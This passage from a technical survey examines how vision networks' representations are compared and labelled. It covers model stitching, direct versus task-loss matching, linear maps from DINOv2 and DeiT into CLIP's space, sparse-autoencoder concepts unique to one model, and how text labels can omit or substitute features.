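Suppose a sender gives all red squares nearly the same vector, all green squares another and all blue squares a third. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, these are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A receiver trained on digits classifies the vector (5, 5) as "0", (9, 5) as "1" and (5, 8) as "2". The map

$$(u,v)\mapsto(5+4u,\ 5+3v)$$

sends red to "0", green to "1" and blue to "2". Training on the task finds such a map because it rewards the right answer and nothing else. At no point does the calculation depend on what made the red squares a cluster.

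The same argument works for more classes. An affine map can send $K$ cluster centres to any $K$ chosen points, provided that no centre is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). In $d$ dimensions, up to $d+1$ random centres almost always meet this condition. The final features of a ResNet-50 have 2,048 dimensions, more than enough for ImageNet's thousand classes. The members of each cluster then land near their centre's target, and the receiver classifies them all correctly as long as the map doesn't spread them across a decision boundary. At earlier layers, the stitch has to apply the same small matrix at every position in the image, so it has less freedom, which may partly explain why noise failed there.

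If this explanation is right, the pairing of clusters with answers should be arbitrary. In the example, the map $(u,v)\mapsto(9-4u-4v,\ 5+3u)$ sends red to "1", green to "2" and blue to "0" just as easily. Smith and colleagues tested this on real networks. They cut a digit classifier in two, rejoined it with a stitch and trained the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that an image of 7 counted as "8". When the cut came later in the network, the hybrid matched the original network's accuracy. The stitch had joined the network's representation of a 7 to its representation of an 8, even though the two must differ for the network to tell the digits apart.

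When the researchers also widened the noise clusters, raising the spread from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy with the digit receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The fall is small, but it takes accuracy from above the receiver's own 98% to below it, so changing only how tight the clusters are can make the stitching penalty negative or positive.

Results from untrained networks complicate the control that Bansal and colleagues used. Smith and colleagues found that a random, untrained sender sometimes stitched successfully and sometimes failed. Simple classes can stay separate without training. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 classified plain colours perfectly at every depth, and digits with about 98% accuracy at the first cut and 83% at the last.

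Penalising the size of the stitch's weights did not solve the problem. With a mild penalty, a colour network still stitched into a digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy at every cut. Much stronger penalties broke this stitch, but they also stopped the colour network from stitching into itself. Orthogonality, which Balasubramanian and colleagues encourage in their component maps, is a more relevant restriction because an orthogonal map preserves the distances between cluster centres, so it can't send them to arbitrary points.

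### Fitting for the task and fitting for the features

The stitches so far learned from whether the final answer was right. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, call this task loss matching and contrast it with direct matching, which uses only the two networks' features. If $f$ is the early part of the sender, $g$ the early part of the receiver's own network and $h$ the rest of that network, the two ways of choosing a map $T$ are

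$$\text{task loss matching: }\min_T\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(h(T f(x)),\,y\big)\big],\qquad \text{direct matching: }\min_T\,\mathbb{E}\big\lVert T f(x)-g(x)\big\rVert,$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\ell$ the classification loss. Direct matching makes $T$ reproduce the vector that the receiving network would itself have computed for the same image. Task loss matching accepts any vector that leads to the right answer.

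Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on a basic requirement. A similarity measure should rate a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. Between two networks that have the same architecture but different random starting points, it should pair each layer with its counterpart. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often each method picked the right layer. They scored direct matching both by the remaining distance between the features and by the accuracy of the joined network.

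| Test | Network | Task loss matching | Direct matching, by distance | Direct matching, by accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | ResNet-18 | 63.8% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Same network | Transformer | 24.2% | 100% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Two networks | ResNet-18 | 35.3% | 92.5% | 66.4% | 12.5% |
| Two networks | Transformer | 10.0% | 25.2% | 11.9% | 8.3% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell a receiver's normal features from abnormal ones. In most cases the detectors could almost completely separate the features made by task loss matching from the receiver's own, even when the joined network was highly accurate. The stitch had produced vectors that the receiver never produces itself but happens to classify correctly. When direct matching led to high accuracy,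 the detectors classified its features as normal.

These results support Moayeri and colleagues' choice to fit the alignment map by direct matching with a squared error. Their alternative map, trained to classify photographs by class name, is a form of task loss matching, and its poor accuracy on unrelated tasks fits the same pattern. But retained accuracy measures whether a classifier still works with the directly matched map, and in the table that kind of score distinguishes between networks less well than the other.

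The last row is also a reason to be less confident in direct matching here. DINOv2 and many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, and when both networks were transformers, direct matching by accuracy hardly beat chance at picking the right layer. That task differs from labelling a concept, and neighbouring transformer layers may really be alike, since CKA reached only 34.8% on the same test. Still, direct matching has worked much better within one network than between two.

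### Comparing what the networks ignore

Direct matching can also make networks that use different cues look similar. In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) initially proposed matching the features at every later layer as well as at the join. In a 2026 version, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, they found that this is not enough, because all such methods test only whether one network can use the other's features, not whether both networks ignore the same differences between images.

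The researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-10 images with a few coloured pixels that revealed the class. The second network relied so heavily on the pixels that it did little better than guessing on ordinary images. They stitched the second network's early layers to the first network's late layers, and fitted and tested the stitch on images that contained both the object and the pixels. At the deepest cuts, the hybrid agreed closely with the ordinary network under every fitting method, including direct matching, although direct matching showed lower similarity at many of the earlier cuts.

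Their remedy uses images that one network cannot tell apart. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the early layers $f$ of the sending network give it nearly the same vector as $x$:

$$\frac{\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\le\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. The resulting picture $x'$ need not look like $x$ to a person or to another network. They then fit the stitch on these pictures, with the receiving network's own responses as the target. If both networks ignore the same things, the receiving network responds to $x'$ as it does to $x$, and the stitch also works on ordinary images. If the sender notices only the coloured pixels, $x'$ may contain the right pixels and no recognisable object. The receiver's response to it then says nothing useful about $x$.

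Under this test, the similarity between the pixel network and the ordinary network quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Similarity fell more slowly for a network trained on the same images from another random start, and faster for one with self-supervised training, so the measure ranked the pairs as expected. The pattern held for four architectures, two of them transformers, and for photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes.

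The test is strict because it uses synthetic pictures unlike anything the networks saw in training. Ordinary networks often respond to such pictures in idiosyncratic ways. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were consistently more similar to one another than ordinary networks were. A poor score can therefore reflect idiosyncratic responses to unfamiliar images as well as a difference in the concepts that two networks apply to photographs. The researchers note that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are.

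### What carries over to the map into CLIP

The noise result does not transfer directly to the alignment map, because direct matching fixes the target for every photograph. If a photograph shows a muddy zebra, the map has to send its DINO vector near CLIP's vector for the same photograph. The stitches in the noise experiments could send a cluster anywhere that produced the right answer. Another experiment by Smith and colleagues shows that the fixed pairs matter more than the use of a distance. They joined the first half of a network trained to compress and redraw pictures of clothing to the second half of one trained on digits. They fitted the stitch by squared distance, but the procedure could choose which digit to pair with each item of clothing, whereas the pairs are fixed for the map into CLIP. The hybrid turned pictures of clothing into recognisable digits.

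Clusters still have an influence even with fixed pairs, though. Clustered noise, in which all photographs from an ImageNet class share a random centre, would fit CLIP about as well as the class-only source model in the zebra example. It would capture how CLIP's vectors vary between classes but not within them.

This also explains how direct matching could succeed with the coloured pixels. The deep layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier mostly sort images into ten clusters, so another network can match most of what they represent by identifying the right cluster. CLIP learned from captions and has no fixed list of classes, so its vectors should vary more within an ImageNet class. The danger is probably smaller for the alignment map, but how much smaller would have to be measured.

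One can answer it by splitting the fit in two. Let $\hat g(x)$ be the aligned feature for photograph $x$, $g(x)$ CLIP's own vector, and $\bar{\hat g}_c$ and $\bar g_c$ their averages over the photographs of class $c$. The within-class fit is

$$R^2_{\text{within}}=1-\frac{\sum_x\big\lVert\big(g(x)-\bar g_{c}\big)-\big(\hat g(x)-\bar{\hat g}_{c}\big)\big\rVert^2}{\sum_x\big\lVert g(x)-\bar g_{c}\big\rVert^2},$$

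where $c$ is the class of $x$. It measures how well the map predicts the way a photograph differs from others of its class. If $\beta$ is the share of CLIP's variation that lies between classes, and $R^2_{\text{between}}$ is the fit to the class averages alone, the overall fit is

$$R^2=\beta\,R^2_{\text{between}}+(1-\beta)\,R^2_{\text{within}} .$$

An overall $R^2$ of 0.6 can come with very different within-class fits. If the map predicts the class averages perfectly, the within-class fit must be 0.5 when $\beta$ is 0.2, 0.33 when $\beta$ is 0.4, and zero when $\beta$ is 0.6. In the last case, clustered noise would do as well as DINO. These are the lowest possible values, because if the map predicted the class averages less well, the within-class fit would have to be higher to reach the same overall $R^2$.

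Moayeri and colleagues don't report these parts separately for their maps into CLIP, although their rankings of photographs within a class suggest some within-class fit. Separating the parts requires no new training, only the fitted map, the two sets of vectors and ImageNet's class labels.

A within-class fit above zero would need a control, because even an untrained network preserves some of the differences in brightness and overall colour between photographs of zebras. Fitting a second map from an untrained copy of the source model would show how much of the fit requires learned features. It would also help to compute the within-class fit for single phrases, using the score $t\cdot g(x)$ in place of the whole vector $g(x)$. A map could predict well how zebra photographs differ in pose and background but fail to predict how they differ in CLIP's score for "striped".

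A good within-class fit for "striped" would rule out the explanation that the label merely reflects the class. DINO and CLIP might still respond to different things, since among zebra photographs visible stripes may go together with a close view or good light. The method of Athanasiadis and colleagues suggests a way to check, by generating pictures that DINO can't tell apart from a given zebra photograph and seeing whether CLIP also scores them as striped. The aligned score for "striped" depends only on DINO's vector, so it is nearly the same for all of these pictures. If CLIP's own scores varied widely, the two models would be relying on different evidence for the same word.

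## Concepts that only one of the two models has

A text label can only describe what the alignment map carries into CLIP's space, and a map into a smaller space has to leave something behind. A ResNet-50 represents a photograph with 2,048 numbers. If CLIP's joint space has 512 dimensions, linear algebra guarantees at least 2,048 − 512 = 1,536 independent directions that the map sends to zero. Suppose the vectors of two photographs differ by $\delta$, and $\delta$ lies entirely within those directions. Then $W^{\top}\delta=0$, and for every text vector $t$,

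$$(Wt)\cdot\delta=t\cdot(W^{\top}\delta)=0 .$$

The two photographs receive the same score for every phrase, however long the candidate vocabulary.

The number 1,536 is a count of directions, not a share of the variation in the source model's features. If, hypothetically, 300 directions carried 95% of that variation, a map could keep all 300, send 1,536 others to zero and lose less than 5%. Another map between the same two spaces could drop a direction that alone carries 30%. Least squares keeps the directions that help to predict CLIP's vectors, whether or not the source model's features vary much along them. The map can therefore lose a prominent feature of the source model if that feature is unrelated to anything in CLIP.

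Networks can hold far more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, so few features will lie entirely within the 1,536 lost dimensions, and that number is not a count of lost concepts. A direction chosen at random in 2,048 dimensions keeps, on average, a quarter of its squared length when projected onto a 512-dimensional subspace. Most features would be weakened, and some would become impossible to tell apart, because two features look the same after the map if the difference between their directions lies within the lost dimensions.

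### Orthogonal maps into a smaller space

The number of dimensions also affects the component maps of Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose orthogonality penalty is meant to preserve the relative size of a component's features. Their CLIP model is a ViT-B/16, which ordinarily has a joint space of 512 dimensions, while the base-size DINOv2 has 768, so each component map must send at least 256 directions to zero.

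Taken strictly, the two conditions would then allow only a useless map. If $f_i$ sends some non-zero vector $v$ to zero, the first condition requires it to send every vector of equal or smaller length to zero. Every other vector is a multiple of one of these, so $f_i$ sends every vector to zero.

Training uses the penalty instead of the strict conditions, and the penalty has a floor. The matrix $f_i^{\top}f_i$ has rank at most 512, so $f_i^{\top}f_i-I$ has the eigenvalue −1 at least 256 times, and therefore

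$$\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert_F\ \ge\ \sqrt{256}=16 .$$

With $\lambda=1/768$, the penalty's floor adds about 0.02 to the loss for each component and about 1.35 for all 65, a constant that does not affect training. But the maps that reach the floor preserve lengths and angles exactly within some 512-dimensional subspace and delete everything outside it. The penalty is the same for every choice of subspace, so the fit to CLIP determines which one is kept.

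This weakens the protection the penalty was meant to give. For a head that varies mostly with shape, the penalty stops the map from magnifying texture. But the map can still delete shape if CLIP's vectors happen to vary with texture and not with shape, and the head would then still receive texture words. A CLIP model with a joint space of at least 768 dimensions would remove the floor.

### DINOv2 concepts for depth and perspective

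This matters only if source models have features that CLIP lacks. Researchers can look for such features without using text, with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which it learns from the vectors. Researchers then work out what an entry stands for by looking at the image patches where it is most active, so they can find a feature before anyone has a word for it.

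Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for three vision transformers at once: DINOv2, a model trained to classify ImageNet, and SigLIP, which learned from images and captions much as CLIP did. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi_i$ and its own list of directions $D_i$, but all three share a code $z$ of 6,144 numbers, most of them zero. At each training step, the researchers picked one model at random, encoded its vectors, and used the resulting code to reconstruct the vectors of all three models for the same image patches:

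$$z=\Psi_i(a_i),\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert a_j-zD_j\rVert .$$

An entry thus has to stand for roughly the same thing in every model, or it would spoil the reconstructions.

To find out which models use an entry, they counted how often it fired, meaning that its value exceeded a threshold. If $p_i$ is the share of an entry's firings that came from model $i$, its firing entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i .$$

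This is 1 when all three models fire equally often, 0 when only one ever fires, and about 0.63 when two fire equally often and the third never does.

Over a thousand of the 6,144 entries were at the top of this scale, and a second group clustered around 0.6. Thasarathan and colleagues describe only a "few" as being between 0 and 0.2, where roughly 95% or more of the firings come from a single model. They don't say exactly how many entries are unique to DINOv2, but they illustrate nine. Two fire on lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and two on scenes seen at an angle, one for left views and one for right. Others fire on objects at different depths, surfaces that slope uphill, the top faces and corners of box-like objects, and the brims of domes.

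The researchers trace these concepts to DINOv2's training, which rewards the model for producing consistent features across different crops of a picture and for predicting hidden patches. Captions seldom mention vanishing points, so training on captions does less to make a model represent them. SigLIP also has concepts that DINOv2 lacks, including one that activates on both star shapes and the printed word "star", and another that activates on musical instruments and written musical notes.

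The training method partly explains the small number of unique entries. An entry that only DINOv2 can use improves just one of the three reconstructions, and only on steps when DINOv2 supplies the code, so the loss favours shared entries. Thasarathan and colleagues note this bias towards concepts that all the models represent.

The entropy, however, can make entries look more shared than they are. It compares how often the models fire but not where, so an entry could score 1 even if the models fire on different patches. The researchers also measured how often all three fire on the same patch. On average, they did so in 27% of DINOv2's firings, 34% of SigLIP's and 33% of the ImageNet classifier's, which suggests that DINOv2 has the least in common with the other two.

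They also found that entries on which the models often fire together contribute most to the reconstructions. The correlation between the two was 0.63 over all entries and 0.89 among those with more than a thousand joint firings. Part of this correlation is expected, since an entry that fires more often will tend to score higher on both measures. Still, it fits the earlier evidence that the models share their main object categories and differ in less prominent concepts.

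### Features that are hard to put into words

A larger dictionary, fitted to DINOv2 alone, shows what else a label might have to describe. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, fitted 32,000 entries to the base-size model, which represents each patch with 768 numbers. A typical patch activates at most about eight entries. The researchers then trained linear probes for three tasks and ranked the entries by how much each contributed to a probe's output.

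For classification, the most important entries for several animals included "Elsewhere" features. In a photograph of a rabbit, such a feature is active on patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. It stops being active when the rabbit is removed from the picture, so it is not simply detecting grass or background. For segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object or surface, the fifty most important entries all followed the outlines of things.

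Fel and colleagues altered the images to remove one kind of cue at a time and observed how the hundred entries most relevant to depth estimation responded. They found three groups of entries: one depended on perspective lines, another on shadows and light gradients, and the third on abrupt changes in fine detail, such as those between a sharp foreground and a blurred background. Some entries responded to a mixture of cues.

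Fel and colleagues did not look for their DINOv2 features in CLIP, so their dictionary can't show that any of them are unique to DINOv2. It does show that DINOv2 has features that a short phrase describes poorly. An "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits is active in photographs that contain a rabbit, but not on the rabbit itself. Across whole photographs, it should still correlate with CLIP's score for "rabbit", so a procedure that named it by that correlation would wrongly call it "rabbit".

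Nearly every photograph contains outlines, so features that detect them probably vary more between the patches of one photograph than between photographs. The alignment map compares whole-photograph vectors, so a feature whose value hardly changes from one photograph to the next is unlikely to correlate with any text score. DINOv2 could therefore depend heavily on outlines for segmentation without this showing up in any label.

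Other features should be easier to name. Hundreds of entries were active only on DINOv2's register tokens, extra vectors that do not correspond to any patch. These entries responded to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting and lens distortion. People write captions like "a blurry photo", so CLIP may well have counterparts to some of these entries.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

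Tong and colleagues began a more direct comparison with CLIP in 2024 by collecting pairs of images that CLIP represents as nearly the same although people can see the difference. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) defines these "CLIP-blind pairs" as having high similarity in CLIP and low similarity in DINO. The question-answering set built from them has 300 images, according to *See What You Are Told* (2025).

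A related benchmark tests CLIP models on their own. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes it as having 15 image pairs for each of nine kinds of visual pattern, with a description for every image. The images in a pair are close together in CLIP's space but far apart in DINOv2's. The patterns include the direction an object faces, the number of objects, their relative positions, their state, the camera's viewpoint, colour, and written text.

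These pairs show how fitting an alignment map can remove a distinction. For example, DINOv2 gives different vectors to two photographs of the same dog, one facing left and one facing right, but CLIP gives them almost the same vector, so the regression has nearly the same target for both. The more such cases the training photographs contain, the more the squared error favours a map that ignores the direction in DINOv2's space that separates left from right. The words "facing left" may be in the candidate vocabulary, but the fitting does little to make the map connect them with that direction.

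The benchmark can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose pairs on which CLIP fails and DINOv2 succeeds. A search for pairs that are close in DINOv2 and far apart in CLIP would presumably find some too. High cosine similarity also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ consistently along one axis, and a linear probe could use that difference.

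Later work has reduced the problem by changing CLIP. *un²CLIP* reports that its retuned models, one of them based on SigLIP, do best on average among the methods it compares. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) instead trained CLIP to arrange images more as DINOv2 does, and reports large gains on the same benchmark. A model trained on captions can therefore still learn these distinctions with further training. The gaps in DINOv2's labels thus depend on which CLIP model supplies the targets. Comparing labels from an original and a retuned CLIP would be one way to find these gaps.

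### Concepts that CLIP has and DINOv2 lacks

The map can also supply a word for which the source model has no single feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2, each with 24,576 entries. In CLIP, they found one entry that fires on photographs of car accidents, crashed planes, cartoon drawings of crashes and damaged metal in general. They searched DINOv2's entries for the one that best matched the same image regions. That entry did not fire reliably on all the examples, and the ImageNet pictures that activated it most did not show crashes. DINOv2 had entries for visible parts of the concept, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered both photographs and drawings.

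The two models also differed on countries. One CLIP entry fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 entry also fires on the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest ImageNet examples are lamps. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions CLIP was trained on, which link pictures that have little in common visually.

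If a photograph of a wrecked car receives the label "accident", the map has probably added up DINOv2's features for crumpled metal, broken glass and roads. The label would be correct, but it wouldn't show that DINOv2 groups accidents together. Scoring cartoon crashes would test this, because they don't show crumpled metal as it looks in photographs. If the aligned score for "accident" stays low while CLIP's own score is high, the label depends on those features.

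Stevens and colleagues found these cases by inspecting features by hand, and they do not report how many CLIP entries lack a counterpart. They also started from a CLIP entry and looked for its best match in DINOv2. A search that started from DINOv2's entry for converging lines could make CLIP look fragmented in the same way.

There is also evidence that DINOv2 forms some broad categories without captions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scored DINOv2's features on how well they cover broad categories that contain several narrower ones. Of 491,520 sparse-autoencoder entries across all layers, 479 (about one in a thousand) scored above 0.99, compared with only 6 of an equal number of random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original units. But members of a broad category such as dogs usually look somewhat alike, while a photograph and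 a cartoon of a crash do not, so DINOv2 may well have a feature for "dog" in general and none for "accident".

### Omission and substitution

A source feature with no counterpart in CLIP may receive no label, which is an *omission*, or it may receive the name of a different CLIP concept that it correlates with, which is a *substitution*.

Suppose a source model has a feature that measures how far into the distance a scene extends, and this feature is uncorrelated with the model's other features. For each phrase, the least-squares map gives the depth feature a weight proportional to its correlation with CLIP's score for that phrase. If that correlation is zero for every phrase, the feature's weights are all zero, so two photographs that differ only in depth get the same scores and no label mentions depth. The user cannot tell from the output alone that a feature is missing.

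Suppose the depth feature has a correlation of 0.6 with CLIP's score for "road", because many ImageNet photographs with a deep view show roads, and that no other phrase reaches 0.3. Anyone who names the feature by its best match will call it "road". But the squared correlation is 0.36, so the "road" score explains only 36% of the variation in the feature and leaves the other 64% unexplained.

The next table applies this to four photographs. All values are invented and are in standard deviations from the average. The last column shows the depth feature's contribution to the aligned "road" score, which is 0.6 times the feature's value.

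| Photograph | Depth feature | CLIP's "road" score | Contribution to aligned "road" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway running to the horizon | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| View down a railway tunnel | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Road surface from directly above | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Close-up of a face | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The name "road" would look right for the photographs of the motorway and the face. The tunnel and the road surface show that "road" has been substituted for depth, because each contains only one of the two. If photographs like the motorway and the face are common in the test set, the label will pass most checks.

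A substitution can do more harm than an omission. Someone who wants to make a driving system less dependent on roads might remove this feature and unknowingly damage the system's estimate of distance. Setting a minimum correlation would help. If the user required a squared correlation of at least 0.5, the feature would be left unnamed, and the user could see the omission. The threshold would still miss a feature that correlates strongly with the wrong concept. Detecting that error requires photographs in which the two differ, such as tunnels without roads.

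A feature may also go unnamed because the candidate vocabulary lacks a suitable phrase for something CLIP does encode. One check is to predict the depth feature from all the numbers in CLIP's image embedding instead of from one phrase at a time. If the prediction explains 90% of the variation, CLIP encodes depth and the vocabulary lacks a phrase for it, such as "a view into the distance". If it still explains only 36%, CLIP probably tracks depth only through its association with roads. Maps from CLIP into source models make the same kind of prediction for all features together.

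### How far "unique" depends on the method

A missing dictionary entry is weaker evidence than a failed prediction of this kind, because a sparse autoencoder can split one concept into several narrower entries. A model with separate entries for motorways, lanes and farm tracks can seem to lack the concept of a road. The size of the dictionary and the number of entries allowed to fire affect where these splits occur. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary sparse autoencoders also find different features from one training run to the next. They reduced this variation by requiring every entry to be a weighted average of real feature vectors.

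Thasarathan and colleagues compared the entries of the universal dictionary with those of autoencoders trained on each model separately, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 26% of the universal dictionary's entries had a match for DINOv2, 23% for SigLIP and 38% for the ImageNet classifier, while random vectors produced no matches. The researchers suggest that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. But the low overlap also means that two reasonable ways of listing a model's concepts gave mostly different lists.

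The universal dictionary also describes DINOv2 more completely than SigLIP, reconstructing 77% of the variation in DINOv2's features on ImageNet but only 61% in SigLIP's. The 39% it missed could include information about perspective, so an entry for perspective could look unique to DINOv2 even if SigLIP represents it too.

Depth may be decodable without having its own entry. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to estimate depth in indoor scenes from the patch vectors of three CLIP models, with root-mean-square errors between 0.80 and 0.88. They then removed the sparse-autoencoder features that respond to local content and trained new probes on what was left. The error rose in all three models, for example from 0.884 to 0.948 for CLIP ViT-B/16. The original estimates are hard to judge without a baseline, such as always guessing the average depth. But the removed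 features must have carried some information about depth, although nobody had trained CLIP to estimate it.

Depth information found only in CLIP's patch vectors can't help name a concept, because the alignment map's targets are CLIP's whole-image vectors. The universal dictionary also describes patch vectors, so a concept that DINOv2 and SigLIP share there could still be missing from the space in which labels are chosen. One could test this by averaging each DINOv2-only entry's activity over a photograph and fitting a linear probe to predict that average from CLIP's whole-image vector. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, CLIP's whole-image vectors also encode the concept, and a better phrase might name it. If it fails, no choice of vocabulary will let a linear map name the feature accurately.

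## Labels checked against references other than CLIP

DeiT's last layer holds one weight vector for each of ImageNet's thousand named classes. Each vector links a direction in DeiT's own space to a word, which gives DeiT a small vocabulary that does not depend on CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues used these vectors to check the labels that DeiT's components receive through CLIP.

### DeiT's components described twice

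The researchers ran TextSpan twice on each component to get two lists of class names. For the reference list, they searched DeiT's class vectors for the ten along which the component's output varies most. For the other list, they mapped the component's output into CLIP's space and ran the same search on CLIP's text vectors for the class names. The match rate is the share of names the two lists have in common, averaged over components.

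They did this with one unconstrained map for all components (much like the text-to-concept map), with a separate map for each component, and with separate maps plus the orthogonality penalty, which is the full CompAlign method.

| Alignment map | Match rate | Cosine distance from CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One unconstrained map | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

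The next table shows the lists for one component, picked at random, with exact matches in italics.

| Source of the names | Ten names |
|---|---|
| DeiT's class vectors | wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator, library, shoji screen, bathtub, dining table |
| One unconstrained map | gyromitra, home theater, drumstick, Samoyed, muzzle, bookstore, *dining table*, *medicine cabinet*, park bench, tusker |
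| Separate maps | bookcase, snorkel, red wolf, *barbershop*, microwave oven, bassinet, disc brake, *dining table*, sink, window screen |
| Separate maps with penalty | filing cabinet, snorkel, bakery, *bathtub*, *dining table*, red wolf, gyromitra, *shoji screen*, Norwich terrier, bookstore |

Two random lists of ten names, each drawn from the same thousand, would share 0.1 names on average, a match rate of 0.01. The full method's match rate is 18.5 times as high, and the single map's is eight times as high. DeiT's class vectors come from its own training and the text vectors come from CLIP's, so this much agreement is good evidence that the maps preserve part of what distinguishes DeiT's components.

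But more than four in five names still differ, and more than nine in ten differ with the single map. The test also used a favourable vocabulary, because DeiT was trained on these classes and vision models agree most about kinds of objects. However, the single map was fitted only to DeiT's whole vector, so its score of 0.08 is weak evidence about labels for whole photographs.

The chance level of 0.01 is probably too low. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that many components of ImageNet-trained models encode the same feature, so the lists for different components should overlap. Comparing each component's CLIP list with the reference list of a different component would show how much of the match rate is specific to the component. The highest achievable rate may also be well below 1. TextSpan subtracts each chosen description before selecting the next, so a different first choice can change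 all the later ones. Running it on DeiT's class vectors with two separate sets of images would show how closely two reference lists for the same component match.

The match rate understates agreement because it counts near-synonyms as misses. "Bookstore", for example, is a miss although the reference list contains "library". The researchers mark approximate matches in their example lists but leave them out of the match rate. Synonyms don't explain "snorkel" or "red wolf", which both sets of separate maps gave to this component. The component may respond to these classes, and the reference list may omit them because it has only ten places. Or CLIP's vectors for the two names may match many components, which one could check by counting how often each name appears across all the lists.

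A comparison without rankings would avoid most of these problems. Let $v_k$ be DeiT's vector for class $k$ and $t_k$ CLIP's text vector for its name. For component $i$, one would compute over many images

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(v_k\cdot c_i,\ t_k\cdot f_i(c_i)\big),$$

which is high when the direction that the map assigns to the name gives the same scores as DeiT's own direction for the class. "Bookstore" would then no longer compete with "library" for a place on the list.

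The evidence for the orthogonality penalty is weaker than the evidence for separate maps. If the average covers the 65 components that the paper tracks, the three match rates correspond to about 52, 101 and 120 names out of 650. Adding the penalty therefore gains about 20 names, based on one reported fit of each kind and no error bars. The penalty also brought the mapped vectors slightly closer to CLIP's, which is odd because a penalty can't improve the best possible fit to the training images. The unpenalised maps may have needed more than a single pass of training, or they may have overfitted. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier training rather than from preserving the relative size of features.

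### Whether the class vectors are ground truth

Balasubramanian and colleagues are right to put "ground truth" in quotation marks when they describe the reference lists. DeiT learned its class vectors for the sum of all contributions, not for any single component. One component may vary strongly along the "bathtub" vector while others cancel that variation. In that case, the name is weak evidence of how DeiT uses the component.

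Both lists also contain only class names, so they could agree on a component that responds to edges even if neither describes it well. A mismatch can also come from an ambiguous word. ImageNet's "drumstick" is the stick used to play drums, but CLIP's text vector for the word may partly reflect the chicken leg.

The check also requires a classifier, and DINOv2 has no class vectors unless someone trains a classifier on its features. The match rate for DeiT is therefore only indirect evidence about models like DINOv2, for which users most need CLIP's words.

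### Component scores validated with CLIP

Balasubramanian and colleagues report much higher agreement for their component scores, which measure how strongly a component is associated with a property such as location or shape. For each property, they ranked the components by score and by a reference measure, then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation across properties ranged from 0.68 for DeiT to 0.85 for MaxViT, another vision transformer. When they instead ranked the properties within each component, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.72.

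These figures can't show whether the properties have the right names, because the reference comes from CLIP. For a text vector $t$ such as "forest", the reference measure is

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\cos(f_i(c_i),t),\ \cos(z_{\mathrm{CLIP}},t)\big)$$

over a set of images, averaged over the texts for the property. It is high when the mapped component rates images for "forest" as CLIP does. The component score is almost the same calculation, with the mapped total $\sum_j f_j(c_j)$ in place of $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$. But the maps were trained to make that total point the same way as $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$. If training succeeded perfectly, the two measures would differ only in how they combine the texts and whether they divide by vector length. They would then rank the components much alike even if every name were wrong.

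Suppose a component responds to wet, shiny surfaces and the map sends this variation towards "sea". The component would rank high for location on both the score and the reference, so the error would go unnoticed. A low rank correlation may be more informative because it could indicate where the mapped total departs from CLIP. For DINOv2, the rank correlation is 0.86 for location but only 0.51 for shape.

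Human annotations of the RIVAL10 photographs could replace CLIP's scores in the reference measure, so that labels are no longer checked against CLIP itself. The rest of the procedure would stay the same. Balasubramanian and colleagues offer an informal check. They used DeiT's components to retrieve images for "forest" and "beach", and the images became less relevant as the components' location scores fell. People can see this in the images without relying on CLIP, but images that were merely green or sandy would also look like successes.

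### Pictures made from the labels

Yamauchi and colleagues also ran a version of their test that compared the pictures made from labels with the original photographs instead of artificial images. Stable Diffusion again generated a picture from each set of labels, and the researchers measured how similar the classifier's features were for the picture and the photograph. They again used randomly chosen labels as the control.

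On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, text-to-concept labels scored higher than random labels for all five classifiers. Similarity rose from 0.764 to 0.773 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.611 to 0.636 for a DINO transformer. The gains are small, but the random descriptions were already plausible and every prompt contained the class name.

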